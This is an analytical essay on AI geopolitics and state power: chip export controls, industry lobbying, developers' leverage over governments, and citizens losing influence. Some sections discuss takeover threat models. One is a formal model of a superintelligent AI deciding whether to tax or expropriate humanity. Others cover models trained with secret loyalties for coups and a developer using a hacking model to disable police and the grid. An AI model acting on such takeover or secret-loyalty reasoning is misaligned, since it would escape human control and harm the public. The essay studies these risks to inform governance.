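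The arrangement has raised little money so far. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for sale to Chinese companies, but that sales have been minimal because both governments control the flow. If all the licensed chips sold for an assumed $30,000 each, the Treasury would receive about $4.4 billion, less than a thousandth of its yearly revenue.

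A revenue share also confuses two aims that a tax can have. Taking a quarter of the price doesn't make the chips less dangerous if they would help China's armed forces, and if they are harmless, the case for controlling them is weak. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said of the earlier deal that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either". The arrangement gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Such pressure could reflect a wish for revenue, but also a wish to help Nvidia or to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

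The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 the administration got around this by charging the 25 per cent as an import tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

While allowing sales of older chips, the United States has tightened the rules on newer ones. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that on 31 May the Commerce Department confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer is. Chinese companies may have been exploiting an enforcement gap for 18 months, though some officials deny that the gap existed.

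Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Later in November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on foreign use of advanced American computing. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned customers they could now be sued for serving Chinese clients. Renting is harder to police than buying because the chips never move and a customer can hide behind a shell company.

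The controls haven't kept Chinese models far behind, as Kimi's three-month lag shows, but nobody knows how close Chinese developers would be without them. The controls have encouraged China to make its own chips, and each American reversal gives Chinese buyers another reason not to depend on Nvidia.

### What rivalry does to law and tax at home

Politicians and companies often cite China as a reason to regulate AI less. Supporters of the failed moratorium on state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three assumptions behind it: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow innovation, and that going faster makes a country safer. Abiri argues that if every country drops its safeguards to keep up, all of them face more cyberattacks,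 easier access to biological weapons and AI that nobody controls.

Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is good evidence against a lasting lead, but supporters of deregulation can also cite it, because if a lead lasts only three months, a rule that delays developers by three months would eliminate it.

The claim that good rules don't slow innovation has weaker support. Abiri relies partly on research into environmental regulation, including the economist Michael Porter's argument that strict standards push companies into profitable inventions. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in 1995 that companies usually find such profits without being forced to. A later review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. Small effects are enough to rebut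 the claim that any safety rule would make a country lose the race, so Abiri doesn't need the stronger claim that rules speed companies up.

Abiri is most convincing about safety. A rule against releasing a model that can design a virus protects the country that adopts it, whatever China does, because terrorists could use the model against that country first. But the value of a promise not to build military AI depends on whether rivals make the same promise.

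Rivalry between states can increase regulation as well as reduce it. The administration that opposes strict rules on what developers build has also strictly limited who may use their chips. It also cited national security when it excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work.

Rivalry has a similarly mixed effect on tax. A shared threat makes people more willing to pay for defence, as Besley and Persson's model predicts, and it gave the US government the power to demand a share of Nvidia's revenue. But it also helps developers argue that a tax on compute would help China. An American developer could hardly move to China to avoid the tax, because export controls would stop it from taking its best chips. It could move to an allied country, which would cost the Treasury money without necessarily helping any rival.

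### China, Europe and smaller states

China is limiting its own purchases of American chips. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Kessler telling Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August Beijing let the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s. Each company's American-licensed allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. Chinese-made chips now dominate the domestic market. Beijing seems willing to accept less computing power for now in return for independence from Washington.

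China also presents itself as a supporter of international rules. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. Such a body would give poorer countries access to technology and give China influence over standards, so the proposal is weak evidence that China would accept inspectors in its own data centres.

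The European Union wants both to regulate AI and to compete in it. In 2025 the European Commission said it aimed to make the EU a global leader in AI, and the EU has since relaxed some of the deadlines in its AI Act. Europe's best means of influence is its control over ASML's machines. The Netherlands requires licences to export many of them, largely at Washington's urging, so this power has mostly served American policy.

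Smaller states have less choice. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* warns that slow adoption of AI could lead to relative economic and military decline in some countries. A small country can adopt AI without building it, but will then depend on foreign developers and on American rules about chips. The new controls on remote access put particular pressure on countries whose data centres serve Chinese customers. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea are in a stronger position because they make chips or the materials and equipment for them. Pavel and colleagues note that the United States can't deny chips to its adversaries without allied help, so these countries could ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to the best models.

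### Agreements so far

No treaty limits how capable a model the United States or China may build. The two governments held official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries gave up very little by agreeing to this, and neither can check that the other is honouring it.

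Agreements among larger groups of countries are weak. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, but it excludes national defence. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and dozens of other countries signed a declaration on inclusive AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue includes almost every country but can't make binding decisions.

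Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause because armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful, since the Cold War superpowers limited some of their weapons. But they accept that an agreement needs verification and penalties, and they admit that there are few concrete proposals besides the obvious one, severe economic sanctions.

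The most practical first agreement would probably cover large data centres, because inspectors can find them and count their chips. It could require each side to give notice of very large training runs and let the other check how it was using the chips. It would not cover research on algorithms, and developers could evade it by spreading training across many small sites. In return for inspections, Washington could offer more licences for exports of American chips. That offer was more valuable to China when it wanted all the chips it could get, and will become less valuable as Chinese factories improve.

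## Whether a developer could become stronger than its state

An agreement to inspect data centres would work only if each government could make its own developers comply. People who say AI developers are outgrowing governments may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that a developer influences what the state decides, that the state can't manage without the developer's products, or that the developer could refuse an order and use force to resist it.

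| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer influences the state | Officials drop or change a policy because the company asked them to | The company spends heavily and policy stays the same |
| The state depends on a developer | The company withdraws an important service and officials can't soon replace it | Officials switch suppliers at little cost |
| A developer could defy the state by force | The company disobeys a lawful order, and police and soldiers can't enforce it | Police can close its sites and arrest its managers |

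A company can have one of these powers without the others. For example, American tobacco companies held off federal regulation for decades, but nobody thought they could overthrow the government.

### The order Trump did not sign in May

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An industry must have deliberately and repeatedly turned regulation away from the public interest, so a company getting its way once does not count as capture.

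On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon, where President Trump would sign an order on reviewing AI models before release. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning without telling White House staff. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system and help China catch up.

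Accounts differ about who else persuaded Trump. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* cites a Washington Post report that Elon Musk and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also made last-minute calls. Musk replied that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places all three men's conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which doesn't settle whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before he decided. According to Semafor, OpenAI supported the order, while its opponents had allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff.

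The revised order that Trump signed on 2 June cut the maximum length of the voluntary review from 90 days to 30. Technology companies had pushed for 14, so they got most of the cut they wanted. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, found only one other notable change, the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted.

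Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and a National Economic Council official pushed for the clause ruling out compulsory licensing. But Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the clause from the leaked May draft, so it can't have come from the call on 21 May.

Officials who wanted the order also got much of what they wanted. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes how the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director revived it within two weeks. Executives at several of the largest developers had told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Trump agreed once he thought enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

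This is good evidence that technology executives and investors influenced the order's timing and the length of the review. It is weaker evidence of capture, because Trump may have needed little persuading: one of Axios's sources said he "just hates regulation". The shorter review is also defensible because the government's small testing centre might struggle to keep up with new models. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six.

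Loring, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight by Invitation*, interpret the cut differently, arguing that officials would not have given up two thirds of the review so easily if they had thought it was important for safety. Comparing the two versions can't settle this, and it also misses any influence companies had before the draft leaked. Participation was voluntary in both versions, which may have mattered more to developers than the length of the review.

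Opponents of regulation also make accusations of capture. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted by the law firm Jones Walker. Stigler's theory makes the accusation plausible, because an established company can gain from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The theory doesn't show that the rules are bad, and a company's support for them is poor evidence about its motives either way.

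### What money has bought

Developers still spend little on lobbying, but their spending is growing fast. Golem puts Anthropic's federal lobbying spending in the first half of 2026 at $3.53 million, nearly three times the previous year's level, and OpenAI's at $2.22 million. Anthropic's spending is tiny relative to its revenue, so it could afford to spend far more.

Election spending has achieved less than its donors hoped. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. The money came from two opposed networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state laws, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards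 and has significant backing from Anthropic.

In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a losing Senate candidate, whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

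In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races with results by 4 November, of which the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine. AI groups supplied only about a third of the $250 million, so the count is better evidence about crypto than about AI. A losing campaign can still frighten politicians who expect to be the next target, although in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) thinks the crypto groups' losses have weakened this fear. The phone call in May probably achieved more than many of these campaigns, which suggests that companies have most influence when one official can decide in private.

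### When the state needs the company

Influence is only one way companies and governments affect each other's power. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) distinguishes four dynamics and gives an example of each.

| Dynamic | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A company weakens a state | Meta in the United States and Russia | Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 US election; Russians used Meta's platforms to get round state media |
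| A state weakens companies | European Union | New laws imposed audits, disclosure and large fines on online platforms and AI developers |
| A company strengthens a state | DeepSeek in China | Officials built its models into public services and surveillance, and the company censored topics the state forbids |
| A state strengthens companies | The United States under Trump | The administration repealed Biden's AI order and promoted Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres |

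The cases support Singh and Reuel's main point, that power doesn't simply pass from one side to the other, but they show less about dependence. Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022 and carried on without them. Stargate's money was to come mainly from companies and investors, so the administration helped largely through publicity and fewer rules. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measure of power, and suggest comparing developers' revenue with countries' GDP. That would be a poor measure of dependence, because a government may find a small supplier harder to replace than a large one.

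A better measure is what a state would lose each month without the supplier, multiplied by the number of months it would need to find another. DeepSeek's case could look different by that measure. Singh and Reuel observe that a company that helps a state watch its citizens strengthens the state at first, but the state may later be unable to govern without the company's technology.

Governments depend on developers for expertise because a developer is usually the first to know what its model can do. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or details of how it trained the model. A company also has considerable control over when the June order's 30 days begin, because they precede release to "trusted partners", which the order doesn't define. Just Security argues that the arrangement could give officials indefinite control over the market, but only if the industry chooses to cooperate.

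A state depends more immediately on cloud services, because the provider can switch them off. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud and AI services, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The unit had reportedly begun moving its data elsewhere, so the loss was probably more of an inconvenience than a disaster, but a provider that withdrew without warning could do more harm.

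A state depends most on a company when the company's product has no substitute. In June 2025, during a quarrel with Musk, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk then said that SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. His companies also depended on the state, for the contracts Trump had threatened to cancel.

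Anthropic's model Mythos gave the company a similar position for a time. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and chose which organisations could use it. The government kept using Anthropic's technology even after excluding the company, and the six-month phase-out in Trump's ban is a rough official estimate of how long agencies would take to replace Claude. But the administration also blocked an expansion of access to Mythos in April, according to Jones Walker, so officials could need the model themselves and still stop Anthropic from supplying it to others.

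Singh and Reuel point out that states can also cut developers off from public electricity grids, chips and state-backed cloud services. They cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. A developer would notice a power cut within seconds, while a ministry might take months to notice that its AI model was getting out of date.

### Why a ruler might tax instead of taking everything

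A developer able to defy the state by force would be a new armed power in the state's territory. The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) offers one model of how such a power would behave. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because the next bandit would take whatever he left, and his victims soon stop producing anything worth stealing. A stationary bandit, who controls one area and keeps other bandits out, does better by taking part of each harvest so that people go on planting.

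The stationary bandit will even pay for roads and order if they increase what he can tax. A bandit who takes half of all output gains from a bridge that costs 10 if it adds more than 20 to output. Olson called this stake in the prosperity of the whole area an encompassing interest. The bandit is still acting for himself, and he sets whatever tax rate brings him the most.

A second armed power in the same area makes things worse. Suppose that two rulers tax the same people at rates *t*₁ and *t*₂, and that the tax base shrinks in proportion to the total rate. The revenue of the first is

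*t*₁(1 − *t*₁ − *t*₂)

Each ruler ignores the revenue that its own tax costs the other, so both charge one third. Their combined rate of 67 per cent raises 22 per cent of what the tax base would be without taxes. A single ruler would charge 50 per cent and raise 25 per cent. People are worse off under two rulers, and the rulers collect less in total, so each has a reason to get rid of the other.

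*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies Olson's reasoning to an AI system that far exceeds human abilities. The strong actor is the AI rather than its developer. It seeks resources, such as zinc to make paperclips, and gives no weight to human welfare. At first the government can punish it, for instance by limiting its electricity or computing power. During this period the AI trades for zinc instead of stealing it, provided that people lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it.

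A country's dependence on a developer could protect that developer when it disobeys the state. If closing the developer would cost the country $300 billion and its disobedience did $50 billion of harm, the threat to close it wouldn't be credible. But the government could use punishments that would cost the country less, such as arresting the chief executive, and it might accept a large loss once to discourage other developers from disobeying.

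Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move their production to a less greedy one, and the fear of losing them restrains it. If it has no rivals, it compares taxing people every year with taking everything now. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything, *s* what it can take in each later year from people who have little reason to produce, *T* the yearly tax, and *δ* the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. Taxing is better when

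*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, the AI taxes people if it values next year at least 78 per cent as much as this year. Thompson expects it to be that patient because software has no natural lifespan.

In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, so a fairly patient AI pays them in advance to produce more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can neither credibly punish it nor escape.

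Thompson accepts that an AI with an encompassing interest might enslave people, and argues only that it would avoid pointless cruelty and keep them productive. The model also assumes that people remain useful. Thompson defends this assumption by arguing that the AI would have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc, but it might also have better uses for people's land and energy. If machines could keep *s* at 30 after the AI had taken everything, the threshold would rise to 100 per cent and no amount of patience would be enough.

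Patience also depends on security, as Olson recognised. Suppose an armed power values next year at 95 per cent of this year but has only a 70 per cent chance of still being in control. Its effective *δ* is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67 per cent, so in the example it takes everything. A developer that had just broken with its government and expected soldiers at its data centres would be in this position. The government might also stop taxing the developer and try to seize it while that was still possible.

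### Companies that had weapons

The East India Company is the best historical test, because it had an army and collected taxes. It defeated the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II at Buxar in 1764, and the next year he gave it the right to collect revenue in Bengal. By 1803 it had about 260,000 soldiers by a common estimate, roughly twice as many as the British army. Singh and Reuel mention the Company's army and taxes as evidence that private actors can acquire the powers of a state, but they don't discuss how the Company ended.

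Parliament took control in stages. In 1773 it lent the Company £1.4 million to help it avoid bankruptcy and imposed new rules on it. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill to place the Company under parliamentary commissioners. The Company campaigned against the bill, and the House of Lords rejected it after King George III let peers know he would regard its supporters as his enemies. Parliament passed a milder law in 1784 that still put the Company's political decisions under a government board. In May and June 2026, private pressure on one powerful man similarly stopped a measure, and a weaker version soon passed.

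Parliament later removed the Company's trading monopolies. In 1858, after most of the Indian soldiers in its Bengal army had rebelled, Parliament transferred the Company's territory and armed forces to the Crown. The Company's directors protested but didn't fight. They lived in London, where the Company had its headquarters and warehouses. Its officers were British subjects, and its ships needed the protection of the Royal Navy.

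This is strong evidence that an army doesn't make a company independent of a state that has power over its owners. But the takeover came 93 years after the grant in Bengal, and by then the Company had displaced Bengal's own rulers. An AI developer might likewise be unable to defy the US government yet be too powerful for a small country to control if that country relied on its models.

Modern arms makers are even less able to fight their governments. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, but the US government owns the aircraft after delivery, controls the pilots, bombs and airfields, and is by far the company's largest customer. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, did have soldiers and tanks, but it relied on the Russian state for money and weapons. In June 2023 it seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, but its leader called off the mutiny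 within about a day and died in a plane crash two months later.

Unlike Lockheed Martin, an AI developer keeps a working copy of everything it sells. If its models could break into military networks or run drones, it could use them as weapons with far fewer people than Lockheed would need to use its own. Tom Davidson and colleagues also warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that someone could train a model with a secret loyalty and then supply it to the armed forces, which isn't possible with a rifle. But no developer has used force against a government so far, and Anthropic responded to the Pentagon's threats by going to court.

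### What police and courts can reach

The simplest reply to fears of an armed developer is that the state can find its data centres and managers. A judge can freeze its bank accounts, and police can arrest its executives and disconnect its electricity, without understanding how its models work. If the developer moved its weights abroad, it would still need data centres, and another country's police could reach those.

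Staff are another obstacle. A chief executive who wanted to resist the police by force would need engineers to run the systems and guards to hold the buildings, and most of them would have little reason to risk prison. In 2018, Google employees objected even to a lawful Pentagon contract. This obstacle will shrink if AI can do the engineers' work, and robots could eventually replace the guards.

The reply also depends on the police acting in time. A developer with an exceptional hacking model might disable police communications or threaten the power grid before officers arrived, and it could hide copies of the model on rented servers. This would be easier if the police, the grid operator and the army all used the developer's models. A government can keep its means of enforcement by ensuring that those services can work without any one developer's AI, and that people can still cut the power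 to a data centre by hand.

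## What citizens lose if the state no longer needs their work or service

AI that replaced a developer's engineers and guards could also replace a government's taxpayers and soldiers. People could then lose their hold over the state even if every company obeyed it. The argument runs:

1. States came to serve their citizens partly because they needed their taxes, military service and everyday cooperation.
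2. AI could replace all three.
3. A state that doesn't need its people has less reason to serve them.
4. Citizens will therefore lose influence over the state, and may lose what it provides.

A government losing its wage tax revenue could tax AI capital or live on income from shares in AI companies. That would repair its budget, but if the argument is right, it would also cut one of the ties between the government and its people.

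### Why rulers made concessions

Being needed for their work has not always brought people rights. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers, who had almost no legal rights. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work in several Gulf monarchies and can't vote there. The European rulers Tilly describes made concessions to people who could resist, so people's leverage seems to depend on whether they can withhold something the ruler needs and act together to do so. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a similar argument by Van Noort, who thinks that factory employment helped democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress.

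The best evidence about military service comes from *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), in which the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared countries that raised mass armies for the First World War with countries that did not. Those with mass armies raised their top income tax rates much further. In the United States, the top rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage attribute the difference to an argument many people made at the time that if the government could conscript men, it was only fair that it also conscript the money of the rich.

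Their later study of inheritance taxes, covering 19 countries from 1816 to 2000, found a similar link with mass mobilisation but little effect from extending the vote. Much of the evidence comes from the two world wars, so the sample is effectively smaller than 19 countries suggests. Governments at war also needed money badly, which may have led them to raise taxes whatever people thought was fair.

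Scheve and Stasavage then worked with Massimiliano Onorato to explain why mass armies existed. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) covers 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways let governments move and feed enormous armies from the nineteenth century onwards. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful, so great powers needed fewer soldiers well before AI could replace any.

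The end of conscription in the United States is a rough guide to what people might lose first. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the country lowered its voting age to 18 after a campaign with the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote". It ended conscription two years later. Eighteen-year-olds kept the vote, but the top income tax rate fell from 70 per cent to 28 per cent by 1988. This is weak evidence, because taxes fell for many other reasons. But it fits the idea that people who become less necessary to the state lose redistribution long before they lose legal rights.

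Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues add in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states built schools because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. One study they cite only partly supports this. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Agustina Paglayan argues that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. A state that needs its citizens' cooperation may provide a service mainly for its own benefit, though citizens can still benefit too, as children do when they learn to read.

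### What oil money does to governments

Oil-funded rentier states are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens' taxes. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums up the expected result as "no taxation, no representation".

Countries with a lot of oil tend to be less democratic, but some might have been autocracies without it. So Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself at different times between 1800 and 2006, which removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its geography. They found no systematic tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals.

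Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data by period in *The big oil change*. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. In the 1970s many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect profits that had gone to foreign companies. Lall (2017) found the same pattern after estimating missing values, whereas earlier researchers had left out countries and years with gaps in the data.

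Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) later followed 36 oil producers whose output fell for at least ten years. Ten years after their output peaked, 33 had become more democratic. Many other countries also became more democratic in recent decades, so a comparison with the general trend is better evidence. Relative to that trend, the 36 countries' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points after 15 years. The gain was about 13 points for countries whose output began falling after 1980 and about 20 for larger producers.

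These results are fairly good evidence that oil money harms democracy when the government controls it, although Michael Ross worked on two of the three supporting studies. Researchers still disagree about what oil-rich countries should be compared with. The political scientist Michael Herb argued in 2005 that oil also makes countries richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic. He argued that an oil-rich country should therefore be compared with the poorer country it would have been without oil, and on that comparison he found little net effect on democracy.

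If the timing in Andersen and Ross's study is right, the harm appeared once governments, rather than private companies, received the income. Public shareholding in AI companies could therefore carry the same risk. A fund required by law to pay citizens directly would carry less of this risk than one that paid the treasury, but a legislature could later redirect the money.

### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

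Democracy scores don't measure living conditions. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while a small circle around the president took the money.

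Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and had reason to win people over with public services. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to include Oman among the oil states where most people live in "abject poverty". But Omanis got hospitals, not control of the government. A state that no longer needed its people's work might also provide services without giving them political control.

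Norway is the usual example of a democracy that found oil and stayed democratic. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press. Its public fund was worth more than $300,000 per person in 2025, but the country still taxes its people heavily. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not.

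Drago and Laine suggest watching how much of a state's revenue comes from AI companies. This measure has limits, because their own figures show that very different governments can draw similar shares of their revenue from a single resource. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue, and mining supplies about a third of the revenue of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where nearly three quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

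### How AI could go further than oil

An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and police its streets. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove that dependence too. They distinguish the control people exercise deliberately, such as by voting, from the influence people have because institutions can't work without them. Elections could continue unchanged while the second kind of influence disappeared.

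Citizens could lose influence over the state through changes in revenue, security forces and law. If AI produces most of the taxable income, a government gains less from having educated and productive citizens. Soldiers and police restrain a government today because they can refuse orders and might withdraw their support if it badly hurts the people they come from. Automated forces would lack those ties, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. Officials might also rely on AI to draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens couldn't challenge them without an AI of their own.

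Nobody has to plan this, because ministries automate to save money and armies automate out of fear of rival armies. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that replacing lost wages with state payments could make things worse, because the government would gain economic leverage over people and could threaten to stop a critic's money.

Drago and Laine extend the argument to companies, which pay and train people because they need their work. They call the loss of these incentives, for states and companies alike, the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse. They expect it to be stronger than the curse from oil because AI keeps improving, whereas oil runs out, which gives a sensible ruler a reason to develop other industries.

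On this reasoning, public services are investments. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $10,000 and raises a pupil's future earnings by $50,000 in today's money. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the treasury gets back $15,000 and makes a profit. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $20,000, the treasury gets back only $6,000 and loses money. Parents might want the school just as much as before, but a finance minister who looked only at revenue would close it.

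Yet politicians also care about votes. Retired Americans do little paid work and don't serve in the army, but pensions and health care for older people take about a third of federal spending. This is the best objection to the claim that states neglect people they don't need, and it doesn't assume that politicians are kind. The objection is weaker if the state needs nobody's work or service, because pensioners currently have the support of working relatives whom the government still needs.

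Drago and Laine think rivalry between states would also limit generosity, since a state that taxed AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that didn't. Rich democracies spend about a fifth of national output on social programmes and are still among the most powerful states, so the effect can't be overwhelming. But some of that spending pays for itself by keeping workers healthy and trained, and that return would disappear if nobody needed their work.

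A different objection is that rulers need people to accept their authority. Tax offices and courts rely mostly on voluntary compliance because they can't force everyone at once. Cheap surveillance would make force more practical, so legitimacy would matter less. But people could still obstruct the state. American voters have already blocked data centres they had no part in running, and a hostile population could damage power lines. The ability to obstruct may be the hardest part of people's bargaining power for AI to remove.

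Writers disagree about how likely this is. Drago and Laine describe the intelligence curse as the default outcome, but not an inevitable one. Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions after AGI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. He considers colonialism's devastation of indigenous cultures the closest precedent. Neither the oil studies nor the research on mass armies can settle which view is right, because no state has yet been able to do without its people's work.

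### A state too strong or too weak

Besides a state with too little need of society, Bullock and colleagues consider one that can't govern. They draw on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only where the state and society are both strong and roughly balanced. A state that is too strong suppresses its people. Acemoglu and Robinson call this a despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. A state that is too weak, which they call an absent Leviathan, can't keep order or protect anyone's rights.

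The corridor is narrow because the state and society both keep trying to gain power. A country stays inside only if citizens' organisations grow along with the state, and a new technology can upset the balance. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI to score the power of state and society in different countries over time. It places Britain and the United States inside the corridor, while Iran after 1979 and China after 1949 leave it on the despotic side. The Congo ends with only about 3.2 for both state and society. These placements mostly agree with Acemoglu and Robinson's book, but the agreement is weak confirmation because a language model may well have learned the book's judgements from its training data.

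AI could make a state despotic by making laws easier to enforce. Many laws are tolerable only because officials overlook small breaches. Bullock and colleagues give the example of drivers who roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction. Police usually ignore this, but when Tesla's driving software did the same, the US road-safety regulator had the company recall it in 2022. If a government used cameras and AI to enforce every law that strictly against people, it could find an offence to charge almost anyone with. If one central system replaced the local officials who judge individual cases, whoever controlled it would also control more of the decisions.

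A state could become too weak if private users adopted AI faster than its agencies did. People could use AI to hide money or create false identities, and billions of automated transactions could overwhelm the offices that check them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that slow governments will break up or shrink to a few core tasks unless they reform.

The remedies for these dangers conflict. Encryption that protects a dissident from the police also protects a tax evader. A government could also face both dangers at once, with enough surveillance to control individuals but too little expertise to control a large developer.

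Bullock and colleagues hope AI could also strengthen citizens. One proposal is a "digital twin", an AI model of a person's political views that could answer public consultations or vote on their behalf. This would help people who lack the time to follow politics. But it would mainly increase the number of opinions a government received, and a government that didn't need its citizens could ignore the extra opinions too. A hacked or biased twin could also misrepresent its owner without the owner noticing.

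### Taking power without soldiers' consent

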